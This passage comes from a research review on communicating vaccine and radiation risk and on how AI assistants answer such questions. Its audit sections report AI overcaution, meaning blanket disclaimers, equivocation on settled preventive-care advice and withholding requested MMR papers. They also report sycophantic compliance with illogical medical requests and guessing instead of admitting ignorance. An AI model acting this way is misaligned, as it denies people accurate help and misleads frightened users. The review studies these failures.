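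| Precautionary advice | Several experiments, one large failure to reproduce the effect | Slightly more concern | No |
| Alarming films | A few small experiments | Mild symptoms, mainly in anxious people | No |
| Pictures and stories of sick children | Conflicting experiments | No more willingness to vaccinate, possibly more fear of the vaccine | No |
| Comparisons with flights or bananas | Hardly any | Unknown | No |

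Corrections and number formats should transfer best to AI assistants, because participants in those experiments mostly read a text by themselves, and the parents in Nyhan's study were not told who had written it. Announcements such as "your daughter is due for her HPV vaccine today" should transfer worst. They work in person, when a clinician has the vaccine ready, and Opel and colleagues note that American parents trust children's clinicians more than any other source on vaccine safety. An assistant can't give the vaccine and doesn't have a clinician's relationship with the parents.

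Motivational interviewing falls somewhere between the two. A program can ask open questions and get permission before giving facts. A long relationship isn't essential either, since the Quebec interviewers were research assistants the mothers had never met. But they sat at the bedside in a hospital the family trusted with the birth, and we would need trials with chatbots to find out how much that matters. Nearly all these studies also tested a single message or conversation, so they provide little guidance on how an assistant should answer someone who asks the same frightened question every night.

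## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often leave doubts out of public statements because they fear that admitting them will reduce trust. Companies that build AI assistants also have to decide, for every question with incomplete evidence, whether the assistant should admit doubt.

Openness about a risk takes several forms, and people react differently to each, so there is no single answer to whether it reduces trust. Uncertainty disclosure means telling people what is not known about a risk. A numerical range, such as "between 50% and 70% effective", puts limits on the uncertainty, unlike a verbal admission such as "the evidence is weak" or "experts disagree". Mentioning the platelet disorder that the MMR vaccine occasionally causes discloses a well-established but unwelcome fact, though many people would also call this openness about uncertainty.

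### Ranges and verbal doubts

Giving a range reduces trust in a number very little. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

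The researchers then pooled their four online experiments, which had 4,249 participants. The table gives the change, in standard deviations, from a message with no uncertainty.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.21 |

A drop of 0.55 standard deviations means about 71% of the people who were shown no uncertainty trusted the number more than the typical reader of the verbal statement did. For the range, the figure is 56%, where 50% would mean no difference.

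People seem to notice a range without judging its width. When the researchers halved or doubled the range, readers found the number about equally uncertain. An assistant that gives a range for a radiation risk should therefore explain whether it is wide or narrow. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. The team also tested a real article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

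Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with a disease, which frightens people more than unemployment does. During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a very wide range, from 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.26 points, and only this version clearly reduced trust in the people who produced the figure. Neither version raised trust, so the study doesn't support the hope that audiences reward candour.

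The newest review, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), pooled 28 studies and found that disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of them, it made no detectable difference.

People can trust a speaker and still decline the speaker's advice. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that disagreement among experts and technical uncertainty, such as margins of error, slightly worsened attitudes (by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations) without making the message less credible. In *Navigating doubt* (2026), uncertainty about a new medicine made people think it less effective and less acceptable, whatever the reason given. That may be a sensible response to an unproven drug.

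### Doubt about settled evidence

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism from saying there was no link to saying that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of one. Böhm, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought side effects were more likely, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar across political affiliations, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

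However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of uncertainty. The new text also alleged that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, and that accusation could damage trust by itself. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) says that its results are no argument against openness, and that the doubt people hear should be in proportion to the evidence.

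The upper limit from the Danish MMR study, about one extra case per 5,000 children, would show that proportion. The results on ranges suggest that giving this number would reduce trust less than saying only "not ruled out", but Böhm and colleagues did not test a version with a number.

### Side effects and other unwelcome facts

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues found that openness about a hypothetical vaccine's drawbacks increased people's trust but made them less willing to take it. They described the vaccine to more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Some read frankly about its drawbacks, for example that it was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine, while others got vague reassurance that it was "sufficiently effective" and had "acceptable" side effects.

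According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, frankness about a vaccine's drawbacks reduced willingness to take it only slightly more than vague reassurance did. The vague version therefore lost trust with little benefit. People should also be somewhat less willing to accept a worse vaccine when it is described accurately.

A British trial in April 2021 compared a message written to persuade people to have a Covid-19 vaccine with a balanced one that covered benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. People found the balanced message no less trustworthy overall, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. This matters for assistants because people who ask frightened questions about a vaccine are more likely to hold such views.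 *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) offers the possible explanation that admitting uncertainty reduces trust mainly among people who already believed what the evidence shows.

Some people blame their doubts on the lack of such information. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines said scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group felt key information was missing. But people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and someone who already distrusts vaccines may well find fault with the messages too.

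### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Any benefit of admitting uncertainty should be greatest when bad news follows. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One group heard that it was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure and that some things might still be unknown. Both groups then read that the best research a week later put the figure nearer 40%.

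Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. Afterwards, trust and willingness fell in both groups, but each fell 0.34 standard deviations further among those who had heard the confident announcement. The difference in trust was clear, but the remaining gap in willingness was smaller (0.20) and could have been due to chance.

The true figure of 40% was also outside the range, so the cautious announcement was wrong too. It seems to have helped anyway, perhaps because people had heard that the estimate might change. The experiment can't separate the effect of the range from that of the explanation. Stedtnitz and colleagues varied only the range, in a two-stage experiment with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Giving a range did not significantly reduce confidence in the vaccine at first, and it softened the reaction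 when results were worse than expected but still within the range.

*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) used a scenario closer to the failures over Pandemrix and AstraZeneca. Its 800 participants read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new Covid-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and then learned that the finding had changed. Trust fell less when the original statement had mentioned uncertainty.

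The choice between acceptance today and credibility later depends on how likely a claim is to be overturned. Suppose disclosing a doubt loses 2 vaccinations per 100 people now but saves 10 per 100 in a later campaign if the original claim proves wrong. Disclosure then increases total vaccinations if the chance of a reversal is above 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones, but the reasoning helps explain why the same policy doesn't suit every claim. The chance of a reversal was substantial for statements about rare side effects of Pandemrix in 2009. It is tiny for the claim that MMR doesn't cause autism, so stressing doubt there would lose vaccinations now for almost no later benefit. People will almost certainly find out about a known side effect anyway, from a leaflet, a neighbour or their own child.

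Hardly anyone has tested this on a real reversal. Reporterzy.info reports that 27 of the 28 experiments in the 2026 review used fictitious news texts. Batteux's participants imagined that a week had passed when they had only moved to the next page. In real life, the effect could be weaker if people forget the first announcement, or stronger if news programmes keep replaying it. The BSE inquiry's criticism of official reassurance fits the experimental results, but we can't observe what would have happened if ministers had repeated the experts' warning. The experiments provide decent evidence that giving a range does little harm on the day people read it, but weaker evidence that it protects trust for years.

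### Uncertainty about the model's own answer

An assistant can also be wrong about something that scientists know well. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people react when a model expresses doubt about its own answer. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "It's unclear, but". The researchers chose which half at random, so these phrases did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

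| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers with no doubts | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Half with "It's unclear, but" | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but" | 73% | 90% | 48% |

Answers that began with "I'm not sure" significantly improved accuracy, while the gain from "It's unclear" could have been chance. Participants searched the internet more often after an "I'm not sure" answer (34% of the time, against 23%). They also said they were less keen to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the phrase.

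Much of the benefit arose because the system was wrong half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 33% to 48% when "It's unclear" came before a wrong answer, but fell from 95% to 83% when it came before a right one. If those effects stayed the same for a system that was right 95% of the time, adding doubts at random would lower users' accuracy by about 10 percentage points. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably treat a more reliable system differently, but it suggests that unnecessary hedging can steer people away from correct answers.

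Small changes of wording also have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 92% after "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" may therefore be unreliable, though the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too wide to be chance.

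These phrases help only if they match how likely the answer is to be right, which is called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared three models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People's confidence was a worse guide to accuracy than the models' own. When the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence, the gap narrowed for all three models, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but newer ones also have to express their confidence in words that people interpret correctly.

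### Model doubt and scientific doubt

An assistant may be unsure of its own answer, as in "I may have the wrong figure for this brand of vaccine, so please check the leaflet." Or scientists may be unsure about the hazard itself, as in "Researchers have hardly studied masts and the rarer cancers, so nobody can give you a reliable number." People can settle the first kind of doubt by looking the answer up, but with the second kind they have to decide without an answer.

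Either kind of doubt can occur without the other.

| | Scientists have a firm answer | Scientists do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's answer is reliable** | MMR does not measurably raise the risk of autism | The evidence on phone use in pregnancy is poor and conflicting |
| **The model's answer may be wrong** | How often one brand of vaccine causes a particular side effect | What a rat study published last week adds |

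An assistant can be confident that the science is uncertain, as with phones in pregnancy. But when the science is firm and the model is unreliable, saying "it's unclear whether" is misleading because it presents a gap in the model's knowledge as a gap in scientific knowledge. On vaccines and autism, that wording would repeat the CDC's mistake of describing firm science as unclear.

Kim's participants only partly noticed the difference between "It's unclear" and "I'm not sure". After "It's unclear", 51.5% attributed the doubt to conflicting information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% after "I'm not sure". They attributed it to the AI system's own limits 7.4% of the time after "It's unclear" and 20.7% after "I'm not sure". The wording therefore affects how people interpret the doubt, but an assistant that needs to be understood should state the source of its doubt directly.

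A blanket disclaimer, such as "I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so consult a doctor", doesn't convey either kind of uncertainty. If a model is right 90% of the time and adds the same disclaimer to every answer, an answer with the disclaimer is still 90% likely to be right, so the disclaimer doesn't help the user judge that particular answer. It also doesn't show how strong the evidence about the hazard is, because it would be the same for an answer about MMR and autism, where the evidence is strong, as for one about phone masts and rare cancers, where there is hardly any.

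Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues could compare answers that expressed doubt with answers that didn't. A disclaimer on every answer removes that contrast, though the study did not test such disclaimers. A few participants already suspected that the doubts were there to protect the company, or that the program had been instructed not to give medical advice without a caveat. Someone who reads a warning that way has no reason to check the answer more carefully. Advice to see a doctor is useful when it comes with a reason. For example, an assistant could have told the Finnish parent whose teenager kept falling asleep, "This is unusual after a vaccine, researchers may not have looked for it yet, and a doctor can examine your child and report it."

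## What do AI assistants say about radiation and vaccines?

Researchers audit AI assistants by asking several of them a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers. The published audits seem to disagree, mostly because the teams asked different questions and counted different things as faults. In February 2025, one team rated half of the health answers it collected as problematic. That same month, another team asked about the HPV vaccine and found no invented facts or wrong figures.

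### Two audits from February 2025

The less favourable result comes from an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The questions, which the team wrote to push the chatbots towards bad advice, resembled common searches and online myths. Two experts on each topic rated the replies.

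*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, 2026) describes eight conversations in which researchers posed as 22-year-olds. They took some questions from popular Google searches and others from a questionnaire that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies, with items such as "vaccine safety data are often fabricated".

The table compares the two audits. The model versions in the first column come from *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026).

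| | Tiller's audit | HPV audit |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Meta AI (Llama 3.3), Grok 2 | ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Docus (a specialised health program) |
| Answers | 250 on five topics | About 180 on one vaccine |
| What counted as a fault | Anything that could plausibly lead a layperson to harm or to an ineffective treatment | Claims or figures that conflict with current evidence and guidelines |
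| Result | 30% somewhat problematic, 20% highly problematic | No invented information or wrong figures; every answer neutral or in favour of vaccination |

Tiller's overall figure overstates how poorly chatbots answer questions about vaccines. Of the five topics, chatbots answered vaccine questions best and nutrition questions worst, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The team also accepts that its adversarial questions may have made bad answers look more common than they are in ordinary use. The version of ChatGPT it tested dated from November 2022 and was already more than two years old.

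The different scoring also matters because a reply that passes a check of its facts might still fail a check for possible harm. For example, a reply to Tiller's question "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" could list only real side effects but mislead a parent by leaving out how rare they are or what the diseases do. Tiller's team also looked for false balance, or presenting a settled question as an open debate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), Tiller found elements of it in Grok's answer about Covid-19 vaccines.

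Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance. BMJ Group reports 29 out of 50, but that figure probably includes answers with milder faults, since all five programs together gave only 49 highly problematic answers.

The HPV audit is too small to show that errors never happen. If none of 180 answers contains an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 60, by the same rule that limits what a small vaccine trial can detect. The answers were hard to read in all the audits. The HPV answers averaged a US reading grade level of 10.7 to 13.2, depending on the program, above the researchers' target of grade 8 for the general public. Tiller's team also asked for references, and none of the five chatbots gave a fully accurate list.

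### Vaccine myths and vaccine schedules

Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, built a much larger test, with 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines, in English, Spanish and Chinese. The answers were checked against official guidance and published research. They tested seven models in October 2024 and six newer ones in July 2025.

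| Type of question | Share of the test | Correct answers (average of 13 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Myths and misconceptions | 7% | 93.0% |
| Prevention and awareness | 4% | 90.0% |
| Effectiveness and benefits | 15% | 86.3% |
| Safety and side effects | 13% | 85.0% |
| Dosing and recommendations | 42% | 82.5% |

The models answered about 1 in 14 questions about myths incorrectly, but more than 1 in 6 about dosing. Chen and colleagues examined 150 of the wrong answers. In about half, the model had chosen a vague, general statement over the rule for the specific vaccine, which the multiple-choice format may encourage. About a third broke a specific rule on age, the interval between doses, or contraindications (conditions that make a vaccine unsafe for someone). One answer gave a two-dose schedule for people aged 15 or over who needed three doses. Another missed that pregnancy rules out live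 vaccines such as MMR.

The parent who asks about autism is therefore asking the kind of question that models answer best. Practical follow-up questions, such as whether a child with a weak immune system should get the vaccine, are riskier. The models also did better on widely discussed vaccines, with 90.5% of answers correct on flu, compared with 76.4% on dengue.

Scores varied by model, which helps explain Tiller's results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same generation as the ChatGPT version in that audit, scored lowest of the 13 models at 77.9%, while GPT-4o scored highest at 90.3%.

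All these percentages probably overstate how reliable the models are in conversation. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and random guessing among four options would score 25%. Tiller's team asked both closed questions, which often had one correct answer, and open-ended ones, which produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If the team asked equal numbers of each, 32% of the open-ended answers and 7% of the closed ones were highly problematic.

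More recent evidence on vaccine answers is informal. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a test that a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania ran in October 2026. ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine, gave the correct American schedule and put the effectiveness of two doses at 97%. It also said that the best evidence shows no link with autism. These are good answers, but nobody scored them or repeated the questions systematically, so the test can't provide an error rate. Ross also does not give the model version.

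### Answers about radiation

Fewer audits cover radiation, and most of them used models that are long out of date. The most direct comparison used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. Twelve radiologists, medical physicists and radiographers rated answers to 12 patient questions about medical radiation, without knowing whether each answer came from ChatGPT or a health institution's website. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for scientific adequacy was 5.6 for ChatGPT and 5.4 for the websites, which is not a significant difference.

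The experts may have rated both sets of answers scientifically adequate, but only the website gave patients the absolute risks, which matter to a frightened reader. For CT scans in children, the website gave a risk of about one cancer per 10,000 scans. ChatGPT described the risk as relatively small, gave no figure, and went on to other hazards such as sedation. For X-ray-guided procedures, the website put the risk of skin injury at 1 in 10,000. ChatGPT listed burns, radiation sickness, cataracts and infertility, with hardly any indication of how likely they were.

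*Comparison of Multiple State-of-the-Art Large Language Models for Patient Education* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 on patients' questions about CT and MRI scans. Average ratings were high, but every model gave at least one answer about CT that a radiologist considered very likely to mislead. When asked about having a CT scan with a pacemaker, Gemini warned of strong magnetic fields, which MRI scanners produce but CT scanners don't. This answer would have given a patient a groundless fear.

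*Assessing Large Language Model Alignment Towards Radiological Myths and Misconceptions* (West and Wang, 2025) measured how readily models agree with false or controversial statements about radiation. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, openly agreed with them more often than GPT-4o did. This matters because free services often run on smaller models. West and Wang also set up a custom chatbot to counter radiation myths and compared its replies with real comments from an online radiation forum. The chatbot's replies were highly truthful, and less hostile and fearful than the comments. The instructions a company gives its model could therefore matter as much as the model itself, although a chatbot built to rebut myths might also dismiss a justified worry.

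In *Producing nuclear disaster prevention materials with artificial intelligence chatbots*, Ito, Furukawa and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on 34 terms that people in Fukushima Prefecture searched for in the week after the 2011 earthquake. In March and April 2024, they asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini to explain each term in Japanese, both normally and at the level of a 12-year-old, and repeated every request four times.

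The study measured whether the texts were easy to understand and act on, but did not assess their reliability. When the chatbots wrote for a 12-year-old, 93% of Gemini's texts and 71% of Copilot's reached the threshold for being understandable, compared with 33% of the web pages Google returned for the same terms. But no chatbot text reached the threshold for telling readers clearly what to do, and only one web page did. This is partly because the requests were only for an explanation, not for advice on whether to leave home or take iodine tablets.

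Ito and colleagues also excluded 48 of the 816 texts from scoring because they contained obvious errors. Each program had produced 272 texts, and about 10% of ChatGPT's, 6% of Gemini's and 2% of Copilot's had such errors. Some texts confused the Onagawa nuclear plant with Fukushima Daiichi, or Fukushima's second plant with the second reactor at the first, which could send someone the wrong way in an emergency.

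No audit seems to focus on answers about mobile phones, 5G masts or the treated water that Japan releases into the sea from Fukushima Daiichi. Tiller's questions included "Does 5G cause cancer?", but neither BMJ Group nor Hedrih gives a separate score for it. It is unknown how well assistants handle the tenant's question about the mast, which is harder than most of those in the audits because a good answer has to explain what "possibly carcinogenic" means and say that there are few studies of masts.

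### False assumptions in a question

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the facts stay the same. Some questions are based on a mistaken claim, called a false presupposition. For example, answering "Why is the government hiding the link between vaccines and autism?" directly would mean accepting that the link exists, so a good reply challenges that assumption first.

Models seem to handle the famous examples well. The HPV audit based many of its questions on conspiracy claims, including this one, and no reply took an anti-vaccine position. Scores were also highest for myths in the test by Chen and colleagues.

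AI assistants do worse with false claims that nobody has rebutted yet. In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fake studies of it online. Within weeks chatbots were describing it as real, although one of the fake papers included a statement that it was made up. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that in a study published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims, and the worst accepted more than half.

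The likely explanation is that models were trained on thousands of pages rebutting the autism myth and none rebutting a week-old claim. If so, good scores on old myths are weak evidence of how models will perform in the first days of a new scare, when people are most frightened and have the least to read about it. An assistant that can search the web might find a rebuttal sooner, but it might also find pages repeating the rumour.

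### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view a user seems to hold. It can also mean carrying out a request that makes no sense, such as writing a leaflet that tells patients to avoid a drug and take the same drug under another name. In an October 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, models complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests at the first attempt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The researchers concluded that the models put helpfulness ahead of logic.

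Hints about the expected answer can have a similar effect. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added prompts to radiology exam questions to exploit common human biases, such as deference to authority. Without these prompts, ten models averaged about 85% on the written questions. The researchers doubt that any single defence would work against all such prompts. A worried person can unintentionally give the same kind of hint, for example by writing that a nurse has confirmed the danger.

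In the Pennsylvania test, testers sometimes asked ChatGPT for one-sided support, and it mostly resisted. When they asked what they could tell a doctor to justify not vaccinating a child, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through each concern. It also named a local practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but noted that accepting them is different from signing exemption forms.

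One reply went too far, though. When the testers asked for the key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted, but it listed no papers. MMR does cause fever seizures and, rarely, low platelets, and there are good papers on both, yet Ross counts this reply as a success. A parent who asked sincerely would have reason to suspect that ChatGPT was hiding something.

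The testers also asked for help persuading a sceptical relative to vaccinate, and this time ChatGPT gave five strategies. The evidence justifies treating the two sides differently when giving advice, but not withholding accurate information because of what the user might do with it.

None of these tests examined whether assistants answer differently when a user sounds frightened, although Laily did record whether the HPV replies acknowledged users' feelings. Researchers could test this fairly easily by sending each question in a calm version and a frightened one ("I haven't slept since I found out about the mast") and comparing the numbers, warnings and recommendations in the replies. A model that tends to please users might offer more comfort than the evidence supports, while one trained to be careful might add warnings and make the fear worse.

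### Differences between languages

On average, the models that Chen and colleagues tested answered 86.0% of the English questions correctly, 83.7% of the Spanish ones and 80.0% of the Chinese ones. The questions in the three languages were not translations of each other, so the lower scores may reflect different questions rather than worse vaccine information for Spanish and Chinese speakers. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 100 matched questions, the differences between languages were small and not significant.

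The Spanish average is misleading for another reason. The researchers asked every question in three ways: plainly, with a few worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. On the plain questions, the models scored higher in Spanish (90.3%) than in English (85.0%). The step-by-step instruction, which few members of the public would add, cut the Spanish score to 70.6% and pulled down the average.

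Some models scored much lower in Chinese than in English. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.4% in English and 45.5% in Chinese, and Grok-3 scored 90.1% and 71.7%, while GPT-4.5 did almost equally well in both. The researchers counted blank replies as wrong, so technical failures may partly explain Gemini's low Chinese score.

Language may matter more when a topic is politically sensitive. West and Wang found that smaller models, Chinese models and Chinese-language prompts all increased bias on a culturally controversial question about radiation. This finding covers only one topic. An obvious next test would be asking about the treated water from Fukushima, which China and Japan have argued over.

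### Excess caution on settled advice

AI assistants can also fail by not giving a definite answer. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, compared models' advice with the 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades screening tests, counselling and preventive medicines. They tested 28 models in 2025 and ten in 2026, three of them in both years. In a typical question, a 70-year-old man who used to smoke asked whether he should be screened for a weakened artery.

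The table shows how often the models' advice matched the panel's.

| The panel's position | Match in 2025 | Match in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: recommends it, large benefit | 85% | 93% |
| B: recommends it, moderate benefit | 73% | 84% |
| C: depends on the patient | 92% | 95% |
| D: recommends against it | 62% | 83% |
| I: not enough evidence to judge | 28% | 41% |
| All recommendations | 55% | 68% |

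The models' replies matched official advice best where that advice is "it depends", which suggests that the models were giving this answer to almost everything. A separate analysis supports this, classing 98% of the replies in 2025 and 85% in 2026 as equivocating or telling the user to seek more information.

The models could usually identify the official position when they had to. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked for only a letter grade, the best model matched the panel 86% of the time in 2025 and 94% in 2026, compared with best results of 67% and 88% for ordinary advice. Much of the mismatch therefore came from how the models phrased advice, and less of it from missing knowledge.

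The low match on the I grade is more surprising, since a cautious model ought to do well when nobody knows the answer. The panel gave that grade to 58 of its 142 recommendations, or 41%. In 2025, 98% of the replies mainly equivocated, so at most 2% mainly stated that evidence was lacking. A cautious reply such as "Talk to your doctor about whether this is right for you" implies that the doctor has an answer, so the models did not distinguish a personal decision from a gap in the science.

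The exact percentages may not be reliable because another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, did all the scoring. Its ratings were consistent when it scored the replies twice, but people might not have agreed with them. The panel's recommendations also don't cover vaccines, and ChatGPT firmly recommended the measles vaccine in the Pennsylvania test.

However, the improvement is real and comes from newer models. The three models that the researchers tested in both years hardly changed, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 88% in 2026 and GPT-5.5 reached 81%. Users can also get clearer advice by asking for it. When the researchers asked the models to clarify their first reply or be more definite, the best match rose to 91%.

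Tiller's team found the opposite problem, in that the 250 answers it studied were confident, with few caveats and only two refusals. Both findings can be true, because Tiller's team mostly asked for information, while Johnson and Gaissmaier asked what a particular person should do. The models of 2025 seem to have been overconfident about facts and too hesitant to give advice. Someone who asked whether a vaccine causes an illness, and then whether to get vaccinated, could have encountered both problems in one conversation.

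### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An accuracy score doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of replying "I don't know." Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first gives 18 wrong answers and replies "I don't know" twice, while the second gives 2 wrong answers and replies "I don't know" 18 times. A user can rely much more on what the second one states. Tiller said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "unbelievably infrequent" for a chatbot in the February 2025 audit to admit that it didn't know something.

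In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, tested 21 AI models on 29 patient cases. When the models had only the first few details, they settled on a diagnosis too early and got it wrong 80% of the time, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. They did well with fuller information. People who describe a symptom after a vaccination usually give only the first few details too.

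No one yet knows how often models guess about vaccines in particular. The test by Chen and colleagues can't show this, because it required models to choose one of four options and counted a blank reply as wrong. A model with no reliable information about the interval between two doses would score no worse by guessing than by leaving the question blank.

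## Do conversations with AI assistants change beliefs or behaviour?

Audits measure how good an assistant's answers are, but a parent can read a correct answer and remain unconvinced. To find out whether conversations change people's minds, researchers have randomly assigned participants to talk with a chatbot or do something else. Most of these trials measure people's opinions right after the conversation, and only a few follow them for weeks or count vaccinations.

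### Two chatbots and a leaflet

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,297 parents recruited in the United States, Britain and Canada in March and April 2025. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not had it. The parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 27.

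About a week later, one group got no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of official health material. The other two groups talked with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers had told the model to encourage vaccination and had given it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The default version wrote in the model's usual style, often with bullet points, while the conversational version kept to three sentences per message.

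| Gain in intention over no message (points, with 95% confidence interval) | Official material | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) |
| After 15 days | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) |
| After 45 days | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

The immediate gains were 0.53 standard deviations for the official leaflet, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. By day 45, only the leaflet still had a statistically clear effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. All three effects had faded: the leaflet kept about 44% of its first gain, the default chatbot 31% and the conversational one 35%. The differences between the leaflet and the chatbots on day 45 could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that the leaflet's effect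 lasted longer.

No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the group that got no message. This is only weak evidence that the conversations made no difference, because parents reported just 82 vaccinated children by day 45. The odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the default chatbot as with no message, but the confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 3.31, so the true effect could be anything from a slight drop in the odds to a tripling. Each group had about 324 parents instead of the planned 431. Six weeks is also a short time to book and attend an appointment.

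"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the trial's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, told Penn Engineering in *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). But comparing it to a leaflet may slightly favour the leaflet. Nearly all the parents who got the official material said they had read it carefully, but the researchers were paying them and had set a three-minute minimum. Few people give a leaflet from a clinic that much attention. Parents who got the default chatbot spent over a minute longer on it than others spent on the leaflet.

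### Parents who dropped out

More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. Only 81% of parents in each chatbot group answered the main question afterwards, compared with 87% of those who read the leaflet and about 90% of those who got no message. Most of the difference came from parents who started the session but left before finishing it.

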